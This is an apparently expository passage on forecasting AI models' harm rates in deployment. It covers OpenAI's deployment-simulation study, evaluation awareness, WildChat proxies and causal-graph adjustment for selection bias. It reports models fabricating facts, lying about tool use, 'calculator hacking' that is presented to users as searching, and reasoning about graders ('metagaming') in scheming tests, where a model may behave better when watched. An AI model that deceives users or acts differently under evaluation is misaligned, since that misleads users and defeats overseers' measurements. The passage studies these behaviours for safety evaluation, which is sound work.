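To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, the researchers drew user messages at random from the traffic of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking then graded that response for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The forecast for each category is the share of simulated responses that fell into it. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on GPT-5.4's own traffic.

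The notation X → Y means that model X answers prefixes from the deployment of model Y. The forecast is therefore r(5.4 → 5.2), and it should predict r(5.4), the harm rate in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

Because the prefixes are a random sample of traffic, this design removes most of the arrows into S, and the forecast needs no weights. Some arrows remain because the sample leaves out people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, Temporary Chats, employees, business and API customers, and any conversation with a file attached. The measurement after release had the same exclusions, so the comparison doesn't test how accurate the forecasts are for the excluded traffic.

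The simulation also replaces only one response per conversation, so the prefixes don't reflect how users would have reacted to the new model's earlier replies. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strongest part of the study because the researchers registered them before looking at the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic, registered a revised set on 20 April, and first inspected the outcomes on 21 April. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts simply as pre-registered in its summary of the research, but the main analysis uses the revised set, which was registered after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

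### The rival forecast from selected prompts

The main rival was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set. A failure rate on prompts that made earlier models misbehave is not a forecast of anything in deployment, so the researchers had to convert it. For each category they fitted a line on logarithmic scales,

log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on the selected prompts and q is its rate in production. They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put GPT-5.4's test result into the equation.

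This fit relates the two rates empirically and isn't derived from a causal graph. It uses no covariates, weights, or information about how the prompts entered the set. It works if the relationship seen in past models continues to hold, whatever the reason for it. Poor results from the fit therefore don't show that a graph-based adjustment would fail.

Three models are also very few for estimating two parameters. For sexual content, the three earlier models failed on 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the selected prompts, and their production rates were 69, 53 and 89 per 100,000 responses. The model with the highest failure rate on the test had the lowest rate in production, so the fitted line slopes downwards. GPT-5.4 then failed on 6.7% of the selected prompts, more than any of the earlier models, which led to a forecast of only 54 per 100,000. The measured rate was 110. The published figures for violent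 wrongdoing also imply a downward slope.

For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the selected prompts. The fit gave 0.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 11.4.

A second, much simpler rival method used each category's measured rate for the previous model as its forecast. The table gives rates for ten of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search.

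| Category | Measured for GPT-5.4 | Simulation | Selected prompts, after the fit | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | – | 244.0 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
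| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

### Predicting the direction of change

A company deciding whether to release a model may care most about whether a problem will become more or less common. In 13 cases, the production rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for selected prompts. When the dishonesty categories, which have no selected prompts, are included, simulation was correct for 84% of changes this large.

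Extremism accounts for three of the six misses for selected prompts. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and selected prompts in 7. On small changes, selected prompts did no worse than simulation, with 9 of 14 cases right compared with 8. Simulation's advantage is real but rests on a handful of cases, and the same nine categories recur at each of the three launches.

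### Predicting the rate itself

Simulation predicted the size of most rates fairly well. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the launches, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three launches), the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because any method that ranks common problems above rare ones will produce a high correlation when rates vary this much. In GPT-5.4's traffic, fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

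For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used a score based on how surprising the measured count would be if the forecast were true. If K of N sampled responses fall into a category and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. They averaged the difference between two methods' scores over all categories. To get a p-value, they reversed the sign of each category's difference in every possible combination and counted how often the average favoured simulation at least as strongly as the real one did. With nine categories there are 512 combinations.

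| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rate | Against selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised on 20 April, outcomes unseen | better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After correcting errors in the rivals | better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.6567) | better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.0469) |

The last row contains the study's main results. Simulation produced more accurate forecasts than selected prompts, but the difference was barely significant at the conventional 5% level. Overall, simulation was not more accurate than using the previous model's rate as the forecast.

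The researchers found two errors in the rival forecasts after they had seen the outcomes. One was a mistake in the selected-prompts estimates, and the other was a transcription error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both corrections counted against the researchers' own method, but they accept that the result against selected prompts is no longer confirmatory. The forecasts of 6 March did not significantly beat either rival.

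A few common categories largely determine how simulation compares with using the previous model's rate as the forecast. Simulation was less accurate mainly on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and more accurate mainly on lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold rise that the old rate could not.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better in categories whose rates changed more. Among categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation came closer to the measured rate than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11, and closer than selected prompts did in all four that had them. Among the more stable categories, it came closer in only 3 of 9 and 2 of 5, respectively. However, the comparison with the previous model's rate is partly circular, because the error from using that rate as a forecast is the size of the change, which is also how the categories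 were sorted. Developers can sort categories this way only after release, so they can't tell beforehand whether simulation will do better or worse than the previous model's rate in a given category.

Simulation underestimated the rate of disallowed content in eight of 11 categories for GPT-5.4. For harassment, it predicted 36.5 cases per 100,000, but the measured rate was 63.4.

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, which GPT-5.4 did 21 times as often as predicted. OpenAI's summary mentions tail errors "roughly 10x larger" than the median of 1.5, which would mean a factor of about 15, but the figure of 21 is better because it comes directly from the two rates in the paper. The researchers write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

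Calculator hacking also shows an advantage of random prefixes. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before the model's release. A set of prompts on which older models had failed would not have targeted it, because those models didn't show the behaviour. This was a retrospective check on one fairly common behaviour, so it is limited evidence that an audit would catch others.

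### Where the errors came from

A simulated forecast can go wrong because the old prefixes differ from the conversations the new model will meet, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors with an additional simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own deployment. The ratio of forecast to truth then splits into two factors:

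r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor uses the same model and simulated environment on both sides, so only the prefixes differ. The second uses prefixes from the same deployment on both sides, so only the environment differs.

The difference in prefixes caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. The environment caused the largest errors. For calculator hacking, the total error was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8.

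The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the simulated responses with different software from what serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Simulating tools is a harder problem, because a search engine returns different pages from one month to the next, and an agent that edits files needs the files as they were. Preparing the data can also introduce errors. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from conversations had led graders to wrongly flag responses as containing fabricated facts, perhaps more often for one model than for the other.

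Methods that correct only the distribution of inputs, such as reweighting, act only on the first factor. The second factor is an arrow from a T node to Y on the graph, like the one for test formats that change behaviour, and no choice of covariates or weights removes it. Even if an analyst had reweighted GPT-5.2's prefixes to match GPT-5.4's traffic perfectly, the forecast for calculator hacking would still have been too low by a factor of at least 8.

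Correcting the inputs can make a forecast worse, because the two errors sometimes cancel. Suppose the old prefixes double the forecast and the environment halves it. The forecast is then correct, and fixing only the prefixes would reduce it to half the true rate.

Selection of inputs can still be a major problem. The limit of 2.5 applies to consecutive versions of the same product, whose users make similar requests. The gap between a safety test and deployment is usually far wider, as with the 300-fold difference between GPT-5.5's two harassment rates. An analyst who starts from such a test has to correct for the inputs first, and will then still face the environment error.

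Usage also changes while a model is deployed. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed its system prompts during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. The researchers had drawn prefixes from a long window and concluded that it might have been better to use the most recent traffic.

Later work suggests that developers can reduce the environment error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that simulating GPT-5.5 on its own traffic with improved software gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content. That figure doesn't cover the dishonesty categories, where the largest error had occurred. The changes also meant that the old forecasts for GPT-5.5 were no longer comparable with the new measurements, so OpenAI could not fairly check them.

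For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, OpenAI compared simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5 on the same prefixes. If the simulation environment distorts both rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels in their ratio. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and a fall of roughly 40% in unsafe mental health responses. It used a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so each category had up to a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm.

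We can try the idea on the older data by multiplying GPT-5.2's measured rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, this lowers the typical (geometric mean) error for GPT-5.4 only from about 1.48 to 1.39, and it makes the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing worse, evidently because the distortion differs between models.

### Tests that models recognise

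One environmental difference is that a model may notice it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it.

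| Source of the inputs | Classified as a test | States that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
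| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The classifier recognised the ordinary tests mostly by obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real traffic often involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

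A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. When asked, the model could recognise nearly all of its records on the AIME mathematics problems as tests, yet its reasoning on those problems rarely mentioned grading. Its reasoning mentioned grading most of the time in the scheming and reward-hacking tests, and monitors judged more often than in simulated deployments that such thoughts had affected its decisions. The problem is therefore worst in the tests meant to detect misaligned behaviour.

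Reweighting inputs can't correct this difference either, because the weighted responses still come from a model that may have recognised the test. Test records and real traffic also overlap too little to adjust for recognisability. The classifier labelled about four of the 360 OpenAI-Proof QA records as real traffic, and those four would have to represent nearly 95% of deployment. It labelled none of the reward-hacking test records as real traffic. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the reweighted harm rate will be too low, and the size of the error can't be determined from the test results.

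Simulation avoids most of this problem in chat but has more trouble with agents. OpenAI gave its tool simulator for coding agents the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these resources, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 11.6% without them.

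The next such simulation was less convincing. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with it and with GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge mistook Astra's simulated sessions for the real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models.

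Astra received 34 flags for misbehaviour of severity 3 or higher (0.063%), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). To check whether awareness of being in a simulation explained the difference, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced that awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. This is reassuring, but a model may recognise a simulation without writing so in its reasoning. The exclusion can also distort the comparison, because voicing awareness depends on the model.

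### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators have no production traffic to replay, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat instead. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and come from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations. They then graded the responses and compared the resulting rates with those measured in production.

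Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production data. The 1.75 is higher than the 1.5 in OpenAI's summary because 1.75 is an average and 1.5 is a median. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower harm rate 63.9% of the time, which is significantly better than chance but a weak basis for choosing between models.

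*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a broader version of the same study. Sheahan and Carroll also worked on the main paper, and some of their figures differ from those in it.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | the same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| WildChat error relative to production prefixes | 1.4 times as large | 1.86 times as large |
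| Error for misaligned behaviour, grader sees the reasoning | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Same, grader doesn't see the reasoning | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the two additional models. Their list of categories is also slightly different, since it includes biological risk but omits sexual content involving minors and evaluation awareness. In the third row, the main paper compares WildChat with prefixes available before a release, while Sheahan and Carroll compare it with prefixes from the model's own deployment, which nobody has in advance. The main paper's comparison is the relevant one for an evaluator who wants to know what private data would add before a release.

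The errors of individual predictions vary widely around the average. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of WildChat predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, or a factor of about 11. A prediction of 10 cases per 100,000 is therefore compatible with a production rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. They call the predictions surprisingly accurate, which is fair given the age of the data, but an evaluator could use them only to separate common problems from rare ones.

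The predictions were worst for six categories that the researchers associate with agents, including fabricated facts, lies about tools and false claims to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll write that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, and about two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages.

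That number is hard to reconcile with their other results. They report an average error of 3.6 times across the eight categories of misaligned behaviour, which include these six. An error factor can't be less than 1, so if the six had factors 37 times those of the other categories, the average over the eight would be at least 28. The two figures must use different measures, and the post doesn't explain how they differ. A second measure, based on the same score as the formal tests, also showed significantly larger errors for the agent-like categories. But this score penalises errors more in common categories, and several of the six are among the most common. The evidence supports the conclusion that WildChat predicts agent-like failures less well, but 37 is not a usable estimate of the difference.

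Grading without the model's reasoning, as an outside evaluator would usually have to, increased the errors only modestly overall. The main exception was concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, a grader has little evidence that the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and ranked the models by how often GPT-5.4 Thinking found anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses synthetic scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This shows only that the two tests agree. Neither ranking was compared with production rates across the companies, since no company can see the others' traffic.

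### Corrections derived from a graph

No published study appears to have tested a correction derived from a causal graph against harm rates measured in production. The closest tests of such methods used other outcomes, such as chatbot ratings (Guerdan and colleagues) and hospital records (Ulichney and Coston). Companies may have run tests without publishing them.

OpenAI's comparison can't fill this gap because the simulation avoids selection instead of correcting for it, and the line fitted to selected prompts doesn't account for how those prompts were selected.

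The company has the data to test the correction properly. It could take the graded responses from a simulated deployment and select a subset by topic and earlier failure, as test designers select prompts, while including a few conversations that the earlier model handled well to provide overlap. It could then correct the subset's failure rate using an adjustment set identified from the graph. Comparing the corrected rate with the rate in the full simulation would show how well the correction handles selection, and comparing it with the rate in production would show how much error remains from differences between the simulated and production environments.

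## What happens when the causal graph is wrong

The rules for choosing covariates give the right harm rate only if the graph is right. Analysts draw the graph largely from what they know or believe about how people collected the prompts, so two careful analysts can draw different graphs for the same test and report different rates.

### The same data with two answers

Suppose the evaluators in the running example also recorded whether each everyday conversation was short or long.

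| Everyday conversations | Test prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3,800 | 2 | 0.053% | 70% |
| Long | 200 | 2 | 1% | 30% |

Long conversations make up 30% of everyday use but only 5% of the everyday test prompts. The gap between the two failure rates is probably not due to chance, which would put at least two of the four failures among the long conversations only 1.4% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the rates in the table as exact.

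One analyst believes that evaluators preferred short conversations because they are cheaper to grade, and that the model fails more often in long ones because it loses track of its instructions. This direct-effect graph contains the path S ← length → Y, so the analyst adjusts for length. The everyday failure rate becomes 0.7 × 0.053% + 0.3 × 1% = 0.337%, and the deployment harm rate is

0.97 × 0.337% + 0.029 × 2% + 0.001 × 20% = 0.405%.

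Another analyst believes that length affects neither selection nor harm. In this account, a privacy filter removed every conversation with a pasted document before the evaluators saw the data, and pasted documents make conversations long. Persistent users, who keep pressing after a refusal, also have long conversations, and the model fails on theirs more often. Nobody recorded the documents or the persistence. This collider graph contains the path

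S ← pasted document → length ← persistence → Y.

Length is a collider here, so the path through it stays blocked unless the analyst holds length fixed. Adjusting for request type alone is enough, and the harm rate is 0.175%.

The collider graph fits the table exactly if persistent users account for 5% of everyday conversations and the model fails on 1% of theirs and 0.053% of the rest. After the filter, every long conversation in the test comes from a persistent user. In deployment, five out of six long conversations are long only because of a document, so the failure rate for long conversations is 0.21%. An analyst who adjusts for length applies the test's 1% failure rate to all long conversations and overestimates the harm rate by a factor of 2.3.

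Both graphs produce the same test results and the same mix of lengths in deployment. They differ only in the failure rate they imply for long deployment conversations, which nobody has graded. A larger test or more unlabelled logs would therefore not help to choose between them.

Grading a random sample of deployment inputs would distinguish the collider graph, which implies a harm rate of 0.175%, from the direct-effect graph, which implies 0.405%. For a two-sided test of the 0.175% rate at the 5% level, the standard formula requires about 3,500 inputs for an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 0.405%. The analyst would expect about 6 failures in that sample under the collider graph and 14 under the direct-effect graph. With counts this small, the formula slightly overstates the power, and an exact test on 3,500 inputs has about 75% power. For an unreleased model, the developer can get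 the responses by deployment simulation.

Statisticians call the error in the collider graph M-bias, after the shape of the diagram, and disagree about how much it matters. Some, including Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum, have recommended adjusting for every covariate that precedes the treatment, while Pearl has warned that this can create bias. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated the size of the bias in a linear model. If a, b, c and d are the correlations along the path, adjusting for the collider creates a bias of

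−abcd / (1 − (ab)²).

A product of four correlations is usually tiny. The size of the bias is 0.0016 if all four are 0.2, and 0.0082 if they are 0.3. If the two hidden causes are correlated, not adjusting for the collider also creates bias. When that correlation and the other four are all 0.2, adjusting reduces the bias by 29%. Ding and Miratrix conclude that adjusting is generally the better choice, although *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) still describes the question as open.

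Their conclusion is less reassuring for harm rates. They found that the bias becomes large when the relationships are nearly deterministic, and a filter that removes every conversation with a document creates such a relationship. They also report the bias in standard deviations of Y. For a harm rate of 0.175%, one standard deviation is 4.2 percentage points, so a bias of 0.0082 standard deviations is about 0.034 percentage points, or a fifth of the harm rate.

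### Which mistakes make the estimate wrong

Mistakes in a graph differ greatly in what they do to the estimate.

| Mistake | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | Omitting length → S when evaluators preferred short conversations | The estimate can be wrong |
| Needless arrow | Drawing language → Y when language has no effect | The estimate is correct but may be less precise, or the analyst may find no valid set |
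| Reversed arrow | Drawing label → true risk when risk determines the label | The estimate can be wrong |
| Missing difference node | Omitting T → Y when the product has a search tool that the test lacked | The estimate can be wrong |
| Missing feedback | Omitting the deployed model's effect on what people ask later | The weights can be wrong |

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, counted how many causal effects an analyst would get wrong by using an incorrect graph. Their example has five variables and so 20 possible effects, one for each ordered pair. Adding one unnecessary arrow made none of them wrong, but reversing one arrow made eight wrong, the most that a single mistake can cause in a graph of that size.

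The effects computed from an assumed graph are provably all correct exactly when that graph contains every arrow of the true one. If it lacks an arrow or has one backwards, at least one effect will be wrong for some set of probabilities, though not necessarily the effect the analyst wants. An omitted arrow causes no error if the chosen covariates block the paths it creates.

Their proof covers graphs without selection, but the part about unnecessary arrows also holds for graphs with S and T nodes. Adding arrows to the true graph preserves all of its paths and all the descendants of each collider. So if a set of covariates blocks every path from S and T to Y in the larger graph, it also blocks every such path in the true graph.

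In the earlier example of the more cautious risk classifier, the true graph is T → label ← true risk → Y, so the analyst shouldn't adjust for the label. An analyst who reverses the arrow between the label and true risk gets the chain T → label → true risk → Y, adjusts for the label to block it, and reports 0.697% instead of 0.299%.

Simulations show a similar ranking. *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (2022), which studies how to choose experiments using a causal graph, tested its methods with graphs that had missing, excess or reversed arrows. Performance fell as the number of missing and reversed arrows grew, while excess arrows did relatively mild damage. The paper describes the errors from missing and reversed arrows as irreversible, because collecting more data doesn't remove them.

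A missing difference node is also an assumption, namely that the same mechanism produces a variable in both settings. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which this assumption reverses a decision. An unrecorded factor, such as diet or physical activity, is present in 40% of people in Houston and 70% in Boston. The average outcome in Houston is 0.6 with a drug and 0.4 without it, while in Boston it is 0.3 with the drug and 0.7 without it. (These numbers follow if the outcome depends on blood pressure alone. The outcome formula printed in the paper would give zero with the drug in both cities.) A missing difference node could similarly make the worse of two AI models look safer.

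### Models that change what people ask

Earlier calculations treated topic as a covariate that the model doesn't affect, because the topic of an opening prompt can't depend on the response that follows it. Over weeks or months, however, a model's responses may affect which topics people raise in later conversations. People who find that a model answers dangerous requests may send more of them and tell others, and people who meet constant refusals may give up. The graph then needs an arrow from the deployed model to the request types of later conversations. The weight condition no longer holds automatically, because the analyst needs the mix of requests people would send to the new model but has only the mix they sent to the old one.

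Suppose a new model fails on 40% of overtly adversarial prompts instead of 20%, and its other failure rates match the running example. Weighting by last month's traffic gives a forecast harm rate of 0.195%. But if news of the weakness doubles the adversarial share from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, at the expense of everyday requests, the actual harm rate is 0.235%. That is a rise of 0.06 points from the original 0.175%, three times the forecast rise of 0.02 points, and two-thirds of it comes from the change in what people ask.

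*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) studies a related kind of feedback in systems that warn people about risks. Before anyone uses the system in the paper's example, half of all cases end badly. Staff then act on its warnings and prevent the bad outcome in every case it flags. By the paper's formula, the share of bad outcomes falls to about 22%. If the developers retrain the system on these results, it learns to predict that the high-risk cases are safe and stops warning about them. A system that fitted the new data perfectly would bring the share back to 50%.

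Boeken and colleagues represent deployment as a change of setting, much like a difference node. They show that data from one setting can't determine the outcome in the other without further assumptions or a randomized experiment. One such assumption is that researchers can measure, in both settings, variables that account for the whole difference in outcomes. Their model lets a deployed system change outcomes but not the features of later cases, so it doesn't cover users who change their requests. A developer could measure some of the change in requests in a limited release, though probably not the part that depends on news spreading among users.

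### Assuming more arrows than may exist

Unnecessary arrows don't bias the estimate, so a cautious analyst draws every arrow and difference node that might exist and removes one only with good reason. Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019), in *Variable selection for transportability*, note that leaving out an arrow or a difference node is a stronger assumption than including it. A set of covariates that is valid in the cautious graph remains valid no matter which of the doubtful arrows turn out to be absent.

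The rule selects covariates by the arrows in the graph, which is different from adjusting for every available covariate. An analyst who can't choose between the direct-effect graph and the collider graph has to draw the arrows of both. Adjusting for length then opens the path through documents and persistence, while not adjusting for it leaves S ← length → Y open. No set of recorded covariates is valid, so the analyst can't report either 0.405% or 0.175% as the harm rate. Choosing the higher figure isn't a cautious default either, because adjusting for length would have lowered the estimate if long conversations had failed less often than short ones in the test.

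Taken to its limit, the rule lets developers carry nothing over from the test to deployment. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) points out that if two settings have no mechanism in common, researchers must work out the effect from scratch in the target setting. An AI developer would then have to grade the system's outputs on deployment inputs.

When a valid set does exist, the usual harm is a less precise estimate. Suppose English makes up 90% of the everyday test prompts but 50% of everyday use, and language has no effect on failure. An analyst who adjusts for language gives the 400 prompts in other languages the same total weight as the 3,600 in English. The expected estimate doesn't change, but its standard error rises from 0.049 to about 0.081 percentage points. The 4,000 everyday prompts then give as much precision as about 1,440 would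 without the adjustment.

Mehrotra and colleagues simulated this trade-off. They generated 5,000 datasets of 5,000 people from each of three models, with about half the people in the study and half in the target population. The true treatment effect was 70 in the study and 40 in the target population. They estimated the target effect with regressions that each adjusted for a different set of covariates.

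Every set that included the one necessary covariate was unbiased. In all three models, the most accurate set contained every cause of the outcome and nothing else. The least accurate of the valid sets added a covariate that differed between the populations but had no effect on the outcome. As a check, the researchers also tried a set without the necessary covariate, which by the simulation's equations leaves the estimate at about 70. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) reports the same pattern for weighting, where covariates that differ between the populations but don't change the treatment's effect increase the variance, and covariates that change the effect but don't differ between the populations reduce it.

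These results suggest that evaluators should prioritize recording what makes models fail over recording everything that distinguishes the test from deployment. But the simulation used regressions of the correct form, which could extrapolate safely to people unlike those in the study. Mehrotra and colleagues warn that the estimates may be biased if the form is wrong, and nobody knows the correct form for rare harmful responses.

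They also estimated a difference between two treatments, which can require fewer covariates than an average. In their example of a programme to prevent cognitive decline, adjusting for blood pressure alone gives the correct difference in risk, 12.1 percentage points. But it gives a risk without the programme of 63.2% instead of the true 68.0%, because it omits a gene that raises the risk in both groups. The deployment harm rate is an average, so estimating it requires the larger set of covariates. A comparison between two models may still be correct without a covariate that adds the same amount to both failure rates.

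### Working with several graphs

The cautious rule doesn't work when the analyst is unsure of an arrow's direction. A long conversation may make a harmful response more likely, or a harmful response may prolong the conversation, but drawing both arrows would create a cycle, which these methods don't allow. The analyst can instead draw each plausible graph and list its valid adjustment sets.

| Role of length in everyday conversations | Valid set | Harm rate |
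|---|---|---|
| Affects selection and harm | {type, length} | 0.405% |
| Affects harm, and has changed since the test (T → length) | {type, length} | 0.405% |
| Collider only | {type} | 0.175% |
| Affects selection and harm, and is also a collider | None | No estimate |

If only the first two rows are plausible, the analyst can adjust for type and length without deciding why the lengths differ. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the same principle, that two graphs agree about an effect if they share a valid adjustment set. If the collider graph is also plausible, no adjustment set is valid in every graph, and the analyst should report both 0.175% and 0.405%, with the assumptions behind each. The true rate may lie outside this range, because the fourth graph or one nobody considered may be correct.

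Even when the graphs are very small, there may not be a set of covariates that works in all of them. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025), in *Transportability without Graphs*, draw four graphs with the same two recorded covariates, Z and W, and look for sets that remove both confounding and the differences between two populations. Only {Z, W} works in one graph, only {Z} works in another, either {W} or no covariates works in a third, and no set works in the fourth.

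Sometimes the plausible graphs all fit the data equally well. The chain A → B → C and the common cause A ← B → C both imply that A and C are independent once B is held fixed, so no amount of data on the three variables can distinguish them without further assumptions. Data can distinguish both from the collider A → B ← C. Programs that learn graphs from data therefore often return a class of graphs, drawn as one diagram in which some lines have no direction.

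*Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (Perković, Textor and colleagues, 2016) gives a necessary and sufficient criterion for an adjustment set to be valid in every graph of a Markov equivalence class, so analysts don't have to check the graphs one by one. If the class has any such sets, an analyst can find them all by working in one suitably chosen graph from the class, and the free program dagitty does this. The criterion also covers classes of graphs with hidden common causes. The conference version, *A Complete Generalized Adjustment Criterion* (2015), adds that an analyst with a single graph can sometimes reinterpret it as such a class, and so find sets that remain valid if certain hidden causes exist.

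Perković and colleagues assume that no unrecorded variables affect selection, so developers can't apply the criterion directly to most safety tests. They could still use it on a random sample of traffic, for example to find which covariates to adjust for to remove confounding when users chose between models.

Another approach is to give each graph a probability and average their estimates. With equal probabilities, the direct-effect and collider graphs average 0.29%. This is a reasonable figure for expected harm, but it is wrong under either graph. The test results can't improve the probabilities, because both graphs predict those results equally well, but graded deployment inputs can. If a random sample of 1,000 deployment inputs contained one failure, the probability of the collider graph would rise from 50% to about 81%, and the average would fall to 0.22%.

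Lelova and colleagues calculate such probabilities for sets of covariates instead of whole graphs. They combine an experiment in one population with ordinary records from another that include outcomes. If adjusting for a set removes both confounding and the differences between the populations, then people with the same covariates and treatment should have the same outcomes in both sources. The method compares how well a model that uses the records and one that ignores them predict the experimental results, then converts the comparison into a probability that the set is valid. Every set starts at 50%, because records from one population contain no information about whether a result carries over from another.

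The method assumes that two biases never cancel exactly. It also needs outcomes from the target population, so it can't distinguish between the two graphs in the running example until someone grades deployment responses.

### Checking parts of a graph

Some checks that take less work can expose particular mistakes. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested for selection on earlier failures in a benchmark of grammatical errors in 30 languages. Linguists wrote sentences to trick language models, and a sentence qualified only if it was misjudged by at least two of five models, which came from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. The researchers then rescored every model on the sentences that would have qualified without a given company's model.

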